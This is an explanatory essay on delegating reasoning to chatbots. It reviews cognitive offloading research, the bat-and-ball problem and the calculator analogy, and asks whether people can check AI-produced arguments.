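# Delegating thinking to generative AI: its effect on human reasoning, and the biases AI learns from human text

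## Offloading thought, and learning from text: the background

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The chatbot runs on a language model, which is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers through which a computer passes its input) that developers train to predict text and then adjust to make it a useful assistant. People use chatbots for spelling and arithmetic, but also for thinking that until recently a person had to do, such as judging an argument or choosing between two plans. Psychologists study this delegation as cognitive offloading. A largely separate body of research in computer science examines what language models learn from human writing, including its errors.

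### Cognitive offloading

In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016) define the term as using physical action to make a task less mentally demanding. Tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture counts, because it avoids the need to rotate the picture mentally. Setting a phone reminder for an appointment also counts. In the Psychonomic Society interview *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert gives the simple example of writing down a shopping list instead of remembering it. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is AI making us stupid?* that people also offload arithmetic to calculators and route-finding to satellite navigation.

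Offloading improves performance, and the gain can be large. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which participants drag numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on a screen, while remembering to drag some of them to a different edge. People who rely on memory typically place 50–60% of those exceptions correctly. People who set themselves a reminder, by moving each exception next to its proper edge as soon as it appears, place 90–100% correctly. Memory aids also bring strong improvements outside the laboratory, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*.

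People also offload more often than is best for them. In one version of the circle task, participants earn more points for items they remember unaided. Someone who remembers 55% of the circles, at 10 points each, averages 5.5 points per circle, so they should use a reminder if it guarantees 6 points per circle but not if it guarantees 5. Participants in these studies consistently use reminders more often than their own scores justify, partly because they act on their beliefs about their memory. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, those beliefs predicted who would set reminders even though they were uncorrelated with how well people actually remembered.

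Offloading improves performance on the task at hand but weakens memory once the aid is gone. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) asked 172 students to copy layouts of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. Students could offload by looking back often and copying a picture or two each time, or they could study the layout for longer and hold more of it in mind. For half the students, reopening the original took two seconds. This delay made them offload less, and they did worse than the others at the copying but better on a surprise memory test afterwards.

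A second experiment, with another 172 participants, showed that offloading still impaired memory when people were warned about the test but chose for themselves how much to offload. In a third, the researchers forced some participants to offload as much as possible but told them the test was coming, and these participants made up for almost all of the memory loss. The harm therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether the person is trying to learn, which fits Cash and colleagues' view that people remember less partly because they put less effort into studying what a computer will store for them.

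These students lost only a set of picture layouts, and nothing in the experiments suggests that their memory itself got worse. The wider literature is also less settled than popular accounts imply. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) note in *Get the unbalance right* that other researchers have not always replicated some well-known findings, such as poorer memory for statements that people had saved on a computer. They call worries about long-term harm "currently mainly speculative".

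Most of that research concerns tools that take over one mental process each. TIME (2026) lists notebooks for memory, calculators for computation and maps for navigation, and notes that people can now also offload summarising, analysis, finding ideas and making decisions. "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours," Risko told the magazine. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) describes the same expansion, from storage and look-up to comprehension, reasoning and planning. Typing a question into a chatbot barely counts as physical action, so the term "offloading" has broadened to cover using almost anything outside the head to reduce mental work. It is disputed whether a chatbot is just a calculator for words, as its defenders often suggest.

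In Australia, nearly 80% of students and two-thirds of early secondary teachers report using AI, according to figures collected by Lodge and Loble (2026) in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*. These figures cover one country and don't measure how much thinking users delegate. People use AI for a wide range of tasks. TIME mentions wedding toasts, tax returns and help with the trauma of war, and programmers have models write code, tests and documentation. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants finished short programming tasks significantly faster with a chatbot. The chatbot used a modest model that ran on the researchers' own hardware with extended reasoning switched off, and it was far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

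### How a language model is made

To build a language model, developers first gather an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, including web pages, books, news articles, forum arguments and computer programs. Software splits this text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the piece that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's numbers so that piece would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this over trillions of pieces.

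Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge. To predict the next line of a recipe, a model needs some knowledge of cooking, and to predict the last line of a proof, it needs some knowledge of the proof. Models learn grammar, facts and patterns of argument because these reduce prediction error. They learn human mistakes for the same reason. If many writers make the same mistake at the same point in an argument, predicting that mistake reduces the error too, and pretraining has no separate signal for truth.

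After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, because many web pages list one question after another. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually in several stages. Developers first train it on example conversations with good answers, written by people or by other models. They then collect ratings, often by asking people to pick the better of two answers, and adjust the model towards the kind of answers raters prefer. For problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that has to pass tests, they reward the model for getting it right. This last kind of training has taught recent models to write out their working at length before they answer.

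PsyPost's *Are you suffering from cognitive atrophy due to AI overuse?* describes generative AI as predicting likely words from patterns in its data. This fairly describes pretraining, and a finished model still produces text one piece at a time, but post-training changes which words are likely, sometimes drastically. Human judgment enters through the original text, the examples and the ratings. Rewards for checked answers counteract this influence, since sounding plausible does not help a wrong answer pass a test suite. This outline is not enough to determine which human errors survive into the finished product.

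### Bias, intuition and the bat and the ball

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from a stated standard of good reasoning, such as logic, probability or arithmetic. Without a stated standard, "bias" means little more than disagreement. The best-known example comes from Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 altogether. The bat is $1 more expensive than the ball, so what is the price of the ball?

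For most people, the first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. If that were right, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Subtracting the extra dollar that the bat costs from the actual total of $1.10 leaves 10 cents, which is twice the price of the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

The mistakes reflect a bias, and not just the difficulty of the sum, because they cluster on 10 cents. Frederick found 10 cents crossed out next to a 5 in the margins of people's answer sheets, and never the reverse. People do much better on a problem with the same structure whose numbers offer no tempting split: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The error is also a blind spot, because the people who make it are badly placed to notice it. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who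 answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

Psychologists usually explain the item by distinguishing intuitive from deliberate thinking, also known as System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2. Intuitive thinking needs little working memory (the small store that holds what a person is attending to) and, once triggered, runs to completion on its own. Deliberate thinking depends on working memory and tends to be slow, conscious and limited to one thing at a time. These definitions come from *Metareasoning*, which adds that deliberate thinking is less prone to bias but not immune, since a person can reason carefully with the wrong method.

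Frederick combined the bat-and-ball question with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The right answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half the lake? The right answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. He gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got nothing right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best of the groups he tested, slightly fewer than half got all three right.

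The test has become a standard instrument, though what it measures is less clear than its name suggests. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that the questions require some skill with numbers as well as a willingness to doubt one's first thought. The idea that people get the right answer by slowly correcting a quick wrong one also has less support now, since many evidently reach it by intuition. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises research in which correct answers became only slightly rarer when people were under time pressure or had another task loading their memory, and most people who were right after a second look had been right at first.

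Frederick has also had to revise his own view. In 2005 he wrote that a moment's reflection would expose the error in the bat-and-ball problem, and that "catching that error is tantamount to solving the problem". After 59 further studies with 72,310 participants, Meyer and Frederick (2023) reported in *The formation and revision of intuitions* that the wrong intuition often survives whatever reflection an experimenter can induce. Many people stand by 10 cents even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicts it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions "can be very sticky", even when very little thought went into them. This weakens the common advice to use AI freely and just check its output, because checking also takes deliberate thinking and can fail in the same way.

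### Judging someone else's answer

A recent experiment resembles the situation of a chatbot user. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) showed people bat-and-ball-type problems with answers attached, and asked them to judge whether each answer was correct rather than solve the problem themselves. In a pretest, 35 people judged the answers without any indication of their source. They accepted the right answers only about half the time and rejected the tempting wrong ones 62–65% of the time. They made no mistakes on simple sums such as three apples plus four apples.

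In the main study, 103 participants saw the label "ChatGPT" on half of the answers and "Computer" on the rest. They accepted 68.0% of the ChatGPT answers and 63.4% of the others, but the difference was clear only on the simple sums, where every answer was correct. On the tempting problems, the label made no significant difference. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, so the experiment did not test what ChatGPT would have replied. The results suggest that an AI's name is not what makes a wrong answer hard to reject. Pretest participants, who saw no name, still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

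The bat-and-ball problem is unlikely to fool a current model, because its solution appears throughout the text that models learn from. Less famous problems with a similarly tempting wrong answer may still fool it, and they raise two questions about delegated thinking. The first is whether people accept AI answers unexamined (Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny), fail to learn what the AI does for them, or lose abilities they already had. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish another. The second question is which human errors models have absorbed from human text, and which of these post-training has removed or made worse.

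The two questions are connected because people who delegate thinking to a model also take on its errors. An attentive reader would have a fair chance of catching random mistakes, but a mistake that matches the reader's own intuition is much harder to catch because it seems to confirm what they already think.

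## The argument from the calculator

People who compare generative AI with the pocket calculator may be making either of two arguments. One is a prediction that people will hand over much of their thinking to chatbots, just as they stopped doing arithmetic by hand once a cheap device could do it. The other is a reassurance that giving up arithmetic did people no harm and that handing over their thinking won't either.

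*The consequences of outsourcing thinking*, an essay by a critic of the comparison, accepts the prediction but does not find it reassuring. It grants that many people are already moving from producing work to editing what AI produces. Supporters of AI say this leaves people the more valuable part, judgement and taste. The essayist replies that these are also thinking, and that AI does them "better than the average person" too.

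So far the prediction is holding up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of Americans between 18 and 64 in which 39.4% said they used generative AI, no more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Three years after personal computers were introduced, the share of people using them was only slightly more than half as large. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a 2025 survey of Canadian students, 45% of whom admitted that their "first instinct" with a new assignment was to use AI instead of writing a first draft themselves.

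The reassurance needs more support. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Calculators took over a mental task that people used to do themselves.
2. People did not become worse at mathematics as a result.
3. Generative AI is like a calculator in the respects that matter.
4. So people will not become worse at thinking when they hand thinking to generative AI.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 3 is hard to judge without first examining premise 2, because whatever kept calculators from harming people, if they did no harm, is one of the respects that matter. People who use the argument tend to treat premise 2 as common knowledge, but researchers have been testing it since the 1970s.

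### Who uses it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has compared generative AI to the calculator for years. In January 2023, after school systems in New York and Seattle had banned ChatGPT, he said that "we adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class", adding "I imagine", according to Business Insider. He called generative text "a more extreme version of that" and said its benefits were more extreme too. That June, he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", The Japan Times (2023) reported.

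He used the phrase again at Harvard in May 2024. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he recalled that people had wanted to ban calculators, and later Google, because students would cheat. He also made fun of the idea that math education would be "over" once nobody had to calculate a sine by hand.

Most of this is about how schools adapt and how much more people can produce with a tool, so it doesn't establish premise 2. If schools adapted to calculators by no longer testing long division, pupils may well have become worse at it without anyone minding. Altman also accepts that some children use AI to avoid thinking. In February 2026, Business Today's *AI can help kids achieve more but overreliance may hurt learning* reported his answer to that worry: "True for some kids." He then compared it with teachers' early fears about Google, which he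 said had faded as schools changed what they taught.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said in January 2023 that ChatGPT "will be the calculator for writing" and would enhance people's thinking and writing, according to Romero (2023), who collected several uses of the phrase. A high school teacher on the same list hoped that chatbots would become calculators for writing, but said she did not yet know how to make that happen.

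The reassurance appears in an unusually candid form in University of Sydney's *How AI steals our thinking and how to steal it back*. The writer recalls the fear that students with calculators would never again master long division, and says that in the writer's own case it "proved entirely accurate – yet my critical thinking survived". Writing, calculators and search engines, on this view, each took over one mental function and freed capacity for something new. (The article goes on to say that AI can also steal thinking, depending on how people use it.)

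That admission shows that premise 2 is ambiguous. "Worse at mathematics" could mean worse at long division, worse at mathematical problems in general without a calculator, or worse at those problems with one. A person could easily be worse at long division but better at solving problems with a calculator. Only performance without the calculator can show whether people have lost a skill by using it.

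### Did calculators make pupils worse at mathematics?

Some teachers in the 1970s feared that early calculator use would leave children unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead", in the words of a 1975 report quoted in *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). Kelly and Burkell report that 72% of respondents to a mid-1970s magazine survey opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, who are about twelve, and that a common complaint was that the device would become a "crutch". In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that some parents and teachers still thought children would never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide.

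The evidence against them comes mainly from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Ray Hembree carried out the first for his doctoral thesis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984), and he and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published it as a journal article in 1986. The thesis drew on 79 research reports, most of them dissertations, that compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who studied the same material without them. Some researchers let the calculator group use calculators in the final test, and others did not.

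To pool such different tests, Hembree converted each result into an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. An effect of 0.2, conventionally considered small, puts the average calculator pupil ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. An effect of 0.5, considered moderate, raises that to about 69%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

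The 79 reports yielded 529 effect sizes. When researchers took the calculators away for the test, pupils of average ability who had used them did better with pencil and paper than those who had not, both at plain exercises and at problem solving. Pupils of high and low ability neither gained nor lost. When pupils kept their calculators for the test, those of low and average ability did better at both. Calculators made no significant difference to understanding of mathematical concepts, and pupils who used them liked mathematics more.

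Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 later studies found much the same. Voinea and colleagues summarise these two and two others, one of which covers computers in mathematics teaching generally, and describe the average effects as small to moderate and largely positive. Pupils who practised with calculators improved consistently if they could use them in the test, and gained little but lost nothing if they could not.

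The gains were also substantially larger where teachers used materials written for teaching with a calculator than where they added it to drills or used it to check answers. The pupils who used those materials got a new curriculum as well as a calculator, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the calculator itself.

Only the tests taken without calculators bear on premise 2, and their result supports the reassurance. Teachers had feared that pupils who used calculators would be helpless without them. On average, these pupils did no worse than pupils who had never used one, and some did better.

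The exception was grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Hembree found that sustained calculator use in that grade appeared to damage basic skills. American schools have also generally expected children to master their multiplication tables that year. A plausible explanation is that calculators do little harm to a skill pupils already have or are not currently learning, but hinder learning when they replace the practice that would build the skill.

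This is one result for one grade, though, and anyone who divides pupils into enough groups will find an odd result by chance. In 1997, Brian Smith's smaller meta-analysis of 24 later studies found no significant effect in grades 4 to 6. Still, the explanation fits newer work on how children learn arithmetic. A 2025 review by McNeil and colleagues covers how children become fluent in operations on the numbers one to ten. *Calculators as a case study for GenAI adoption in education* (2025) interprets it as evidence that offloading improves immediate performance but reduces what children retain, and concludes that children should use calculators only after they become fluent. That need not contradict the meta-analyses, since Hembree had very few studies of children below grade 3, when much of this learning happens.

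How much pupils used calculators also matters. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981) reprints enthusiasts' recommendations that all pupils have access to calculators throughout school, but that a significant part of early teaching go to number skills "without the use of calculators". Many teachers were stricter. *Calculators and Computers*, from the US government's education statistics office (NCES), reports that in 1990 teachers gave free use of calculators to only 3% of fourth graders and 19% of eighth graders, and never asked 47% of fourth graders to use one in mathematics class.

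So the generation that supposedly proved the fears groundless learned most of its arithmetic by hand, partly because teachers had those fears and acted on them. Similarly, the pupils in the studies' calculator groups still had ordinary lessons. Hembree describes the benefit as coming from calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". Almost nothing in this research applies to children who used calculators instead of learning arithmetic, which is what the critics feared.

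Classroom studies also could not show what happens to arithmetic in adult life. They compared pupils at the end of a course, and many of the early ones were small and short. None followed pupils into middle age to see whether decades with a calculator at hand had weakened their mental arithmetic. Kelly and Burkell note a lack of empirical support for the claim that relying on calculators makes people worse at arithmetic. There is no better support for the claim that adults have lost nothing. In terms of the three claims about AI, the calculator studies provide evidence about whether people fail to learn, but very little about whether they lose abilities they already had.

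### Do such fears always prove false?

A broader version of the reassurance is that people have always feared new tools for thinking and have always been wrong.

The usual starting point is Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC. In it, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory, and that those who read a great deal without a teacher will seem wise while understanding very little. Socrates adds that readers who question a text get no explanation, only the same words again.

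Frankel (2025) says in *AI may blunt our thinking skills* that these fears now seem misplaced, and cites evidence that writing things down helps people remember them. Margondai and colleagues observe that few people think literacy has diminished human cognition. That is surely right about writing overall, but the king made two narrower claims, and neither has obviously turned out false. People who can read seldom learn long poems by heart, so they may well exercise that kind of memory less, though they have gained so much from writing that hardly anyone regrets it. Teachers also see essays by readers who seem to know things they do not understand. This second complaint is about accepting an answer without examining it, a habit that a tool can encourage without weakening anyone's abilities.

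Search engines are a weaker example than either side tends to assume. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that people who typed trivia statements into a computer remembered fewer of them if they expected the computer to keep the file than if they expected it to delete it. This became famous as the "Google effect". Margondai and colleagues point out that parts of the paper have since repeatedly failed to replicate, and they cite it only as "lineage rather than evidence". The best-known failure came in 2018, when Camerer and colleagues reran 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples. They found no effect in the experiment they chose from the Sparrow paper, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers rather than whether people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep.

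Critics of AI should therefore not rely on the Google effect, but external memory can still have drawbacks. The students in Grinschgl and colleagues' experiments remembered less of what they had offloaded. Frankel describes a 2018 study in which people who photographed objects in a museum remembered them less well. In another, from 2019, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them memorise it, and the researchers secretly added a word to the file. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been there all along. These studies do not show that offloading makes memory itself worse.

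The fear that a tool will weaken a mental skill is most likely to have come true with satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on finding their way around virtual environments without help, and those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. When 13 of them were retested three years later, those who had used GPS most since the first test showed the steepest decline in the kind of spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming mental maps. This study comes much closer than the calculator studies to measuring the loss of an ability, because it followed the same people over time and tested them without GPS.

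However, thirteen people is a very small sample, and nobody assigned them to use or avoid GPS, so those with a poor sense of direction might simply have used it more. Dahmani and Bohbot found that heavier users had taken up GPS for reasons other than feeling they had a poor sense of direction, which counts somewhat against that explanation. But a 2024 review by Miola and colleagues, which Kelly and Burkell discuss, concluded that people who are worse at learning routes rely on GPS more, and that relying on it makes them worse still. The same review found that GPS generally helps people reach their destination faster and with fewer mistakes. Kelly and Burkell also point out that pupils have usually learned arithmetic before they are allowed to offload it, whereas a new driver may use navigation from the first day and never learn to do without it.

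The largest body of data points the other way. Margondai and colleagues report that a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. This is evidence against the idea that digital devices cause general mental decline. It is weaker evidence that they are good for the mind, because people whose thinking is already failing may give up their devices. It also doesn't show whether people lose particular skills. Someone could become very bad at finding the way home without a phone and still have no sign of dementia.

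Fears that a tool would weaken a specific skill, such as long division or finding one's way, have sometimes been at least partly right. The broader fear that people would therefore become less capable overall has mostly proved wrong, because they could do without the skill or went on learning it anyway.

The calculator is still the best case for the reassurance, since researchers tested pupils without one and found that they could manage. But those pupils had practised arithmetic by hand, usually before they had free use of a calculator and often alongside it. If that practice protected them, it is one of the respects that matter in premise 3, and it came from teaching, not from the calculator. The reassurance would then apply to people who still do for themselves some of the kind of thinking they hand to a chatbot, but it would offer little to a student who has a chatbot write every essay.

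## Where thinking differs from calculating

The calculator's good record is reassuring about AI only if the two tools are alike in the ways that affect whether people lose the ability to think for themselves or never develop it (erosion). Critics of the comparison have listed many differences between the tools, but several of these concern how often the tool is wrong. An unreliable tool can mislead people without weakening their abilities, and even a perfectly reliable one could leave them helpless without it.

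### Splitting a bill

Voinea and colleagues divide work with either tool into three stages. In the input stage, someone frames the problem and decides what to enter. In the transformation stage, the tool turns that input into a result. In the output stage, someone interprets and checks the result. They argue that students learn only if they keep some responsibility for at least one stage.

Their example is a student splitting a bill with friends. Suppose four friends have eaten $96 worth of food, and three of them have also shared a $24 bottle of wine. If the student types it in, a calculator will add 96 and 24 and divide by 4 to get 30, but it won't show that this charges the fourth friend for wine she didn't drink. The student has to notice that and see that the problem needs two divisions: 96 by 4, which is $24 each for food, and 24 by 3, which is $8 more for each drinker. The calculator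 can do the arithmetic, but the student has to work out what the results mean (the drinkers owe $32 each and the fourth friend $24) and can check that the four shares add up to $120.

The student can send a chatbot a photo of the receipt and ask what everyone owes. The chatbot may choose how to split the bill, do the arithmetic, explain why the split is fair and write a message to the group. The student only has to mention who drank the wine and decide whether to accept the answer. If the student forgets to mention the wine, the chatbot may split the bill equally and explain that split just as neatly.

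The student doesn't have to use a chatbot that way. They could decide on the fair split themselves and ask it only for the arithmetic. A calculator user could ask a friend to set up the sum but, as Voinea and colleagues point out, cannot hand the framing and interpretation to the calculator.

### Which differences bear on erosion

This difference in scope matters for erosion because people get no practice at a stage they skip. Kelly and Burkell distinguish tools that take over a routine step of a larger task, such as calculators, from tools that take over most of the task, such as satellite navigation. A chatbot can do either, since it can proofread an essay or write one. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, adds that pupils with calculators still had to do everything beyond arithmetic, such as setting up problems and constructing proofs, because the device couldn't, so schools could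 reduce hand calculation without reducing reasoning.

Voinea and colleagues suggest that people who use a spellchecker for years may stop learning spellings because they expect it to catch their mistakes. If so, they get worse at spelling, but they still have to work out what they want to say. A chatbot asked to improve a paragraph may change the argument as well as the spelling.

Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, objects that chatbots are "everything machines". The objection is about the range of tasks a tool can do, which also bears on erosion, though less directly. Someone who does every sum on a calculator still practises reasoning by weighing evidence at work, arguing with relatives and planning holidays, but someone who takes all of that to a chatbot may not. How much this matters depends on how many people use chatbots for nearly everything,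 which can't be inferred from the tool's design.

Voinea and colleagues also stress that chatbots give polished answers that seem complete, whereas a bare number still needs interpreting. Osano makes the related point that a calculator gives no answer outside its domain, while a chatbot may give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Polish and confidence mostly affect whether people accept answers without examining them, though they could also help erode reasoning skills if people stop practising interpretation as a result. The contrast with older tools is weaker than it sounds, because a spreadsheet can also produce a polished budget, with totals to the cent, from a formula that leaves out a row.

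People also accept bare numbers without much thought. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator rigged to add 15% to the answers on two of six problems. It displayed 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 minus 1,942, and 648 instead of about 564 for 6,766 divided by 12. A rough estimate exposes both errors. Subtracting 1,942 from 1,992 gives 50, so subtracting it from 1,994 can't give 60, and 7,200 divided by 12 is 600, so 6,766 divided by 12 must be less than 600. Yet only 21% of those who used the calculator for the subtraction rechecked or overrode its answer, and only 7% did so for the division.

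In a second study, the researchers raised the error to 120%, which in one version of the subtraction put a grandmother's age well over 100. This time 61% of students reacted to the subtraction, but still only 15% to the division. A third study offered students the chance of a gift card for doing well, which made them more accurate overall but not significantly more suspicious. In all three studies, students with better number skills were more likely to notice the errors.

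The role of chance is the weakest item on the lists. A calculator gives the same output for the same input, while a chatbot usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so its answers vary. Randomness alone erodes nothing. Developers can make a model choose the likeliest piece every time, and it will then repeat its mistakes as faithfully as the spreadsheet with the missing row. What people lose depends on what they stop doing for themselves, and that is the same whether or not the wording varies. (Variation can even help, since two conflicting answers to the same question are a warning.)

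Language models do produce text by calculating probabilities, which is why a Curtin University lecturer writing in Stuff defends the phrase "word calculator". But this does little to support comparing chatbots to calculators, because it doesn't show which mental work their users give up.

The same lecturer grants that calculators, unlike chatbots, have no built-in biases. Rodriguez Louro gives the example of models that handle mainstream English well but reword or mislabel other Englishes. This is a problem with the answers, and reading a biased answer doesn't in itself make anyone worse at reasoning. Rodriguez Louro also objects to the use of low-paid workers in Kenya to sift traumatic material for ChatGPT, and to the water that data centres use. These are serious objections to the industry, but they have nothing to do with whether AI erodes reasoning. Rodriguez Louro also claims that AI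 undermines independent reasoning, but that is the conclusion in dispute, so it can't also be used as a premise.

### Checking an argument

The cost of checking looks like another point about reliability, since nobody would need to check a tool that was always right. But it also leads to what is probably the best argument that delegating thinking is riskier than delegating arithmetic:

1. It is safe to delegate a task to a fallible tool only if someone can tell when the tool has gone wrong.
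2. A rough estimate is often enough to check a sum, and takes less skill than doing the sum.
3. Checking an argument takes much the same skill as making one.
4. People keep up that skill by making arguments, and those who never make any don't acquire it.
5. So people who delegate their reasoning tend to weaken the ability they need to supervise the tool.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a similar argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", yet an emergency calls for more skill than usual. The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which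 later operators could not be expected to have. Her examples mostly concern physical control, diagnosing faults and staying attentive, so they support the claim about reasoning only by analogy.

Another of her ironies is that the most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most training. A reliable system can therefore erode skills more than an unreliable one, since a chatbot that made obvious mistakes every day would at least keep its users checking its answers.

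Osano makes the argument more precise by separating bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer without redoing the work. If a chatbot gives *x* = 3 as a solution to *x*³ − 2*x* = 21, even someone who has no idea how to solve such an equation can put in 3 and get 27 − 6 = 21.

Computer algebra systems, which manipulate symbols as calculators do numbers, often allow this kind of check. Integrating *x* cos *x* takes a technique that many students struggle with, but checking the answer, *x* sin *x* + cos *x*, takes only differentiation, which is more routine. The derivative of *x* sin *x* is sin *x* + *x* cos *x*, and the derivative of cos *x* is −sin *x*, so the sines cancel, leaving *x* cos *x*. Osano says that computer algebra did not, on balance, cause the feared collapse of competence either, but the evidence cited is Ellington's meta-analysis of calculators.

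An unbounded check can't be done by substituting the answer back into the original problem. One of Osano's examples is deciding whether a step in a proof is valid or only plausible. Another is deciding whether a growing population is better described by an exponential curve, which rises ever faster, or a logistic one, which levels off. Early on, the two curves can look almost the same. Choosing between them requires knowing whether food or space will run out, and someone who knows enough to judge that could probably have built the model. Osano also cites research by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates judging supposed proofs could do poorly, relying on surface features such as format and symbols.

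The rigged calculator complicates the contrast between sums and arguments. Students could easily have checked its answers but mostly didn't, and noticing an error still took some skill with numbers. Calculators therefore seem safe mainly because they are almost always right, and less because they are easy to check. If chatbots became equally reliable at reasoning, users would need to supervise them much less, and weaker supervision would do less harm. But someone has to establish that reliability, which for open-ended questions means judging many arguments.

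### Is checking really that hard?

People are often better at judging arguments than at making them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had 237 people solve five short logic problems and justify their answers. Participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument presented as another participant's, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

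Just under half didn't notice that the argument was their own. Of these, 56% rejected it, and they rejected it more often when it was invalid (66%) than when it was valid (41%). The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. So the same people reasoned better about the same problem when they evaluated an argument than when they had produced it minutes earlier. This is good evidence that checking an argument can be easier than producing a good one.

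It is less reassuring about chatbots, however, because these participants believed they had already given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion, and are worse at telling good arguments from bad when they agree. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming a view has nothing to disagree with. Writing down an answer first would probably help, but then the person has already done some of the thinking.

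Experts also judge work they couldn't do, and everybody else depends on work they can't judge. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that people already rely on pilots, translators, judges and engineers whose work they barely understand. Passengers can trust a pilot partly because they can see whether planes land, and partly because examiners who can fly have tested the pilot. This kind of trust requires somebody to have the skill, though not every user. If the people who would have become examiners also delegate the work while they are learning, there may be too few qualified examiners, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

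The argument is harder to apply to editors who have never written a novel, since they can still be very good judges of novels. They have usually learned by reading and criticising many of them. This suggests that people can keep up their judgement without producing the work themselves. Osano allows for this in mathematics, where constructing proofs unaided need not be the only way students learn to validate them, though they still have to acquire the necessary knowledge somehow. Someone who reads a chatbot's arguments critically may therefore be getting practice, and the argument applies most strongly to people who delegate and don't check.

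### Leaving the checking to a computer

Checking can also be mechanised, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

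Several such programs accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. So checking a formal proof doesn't take the skill of making one, since the people who ran these programs didn't need to be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

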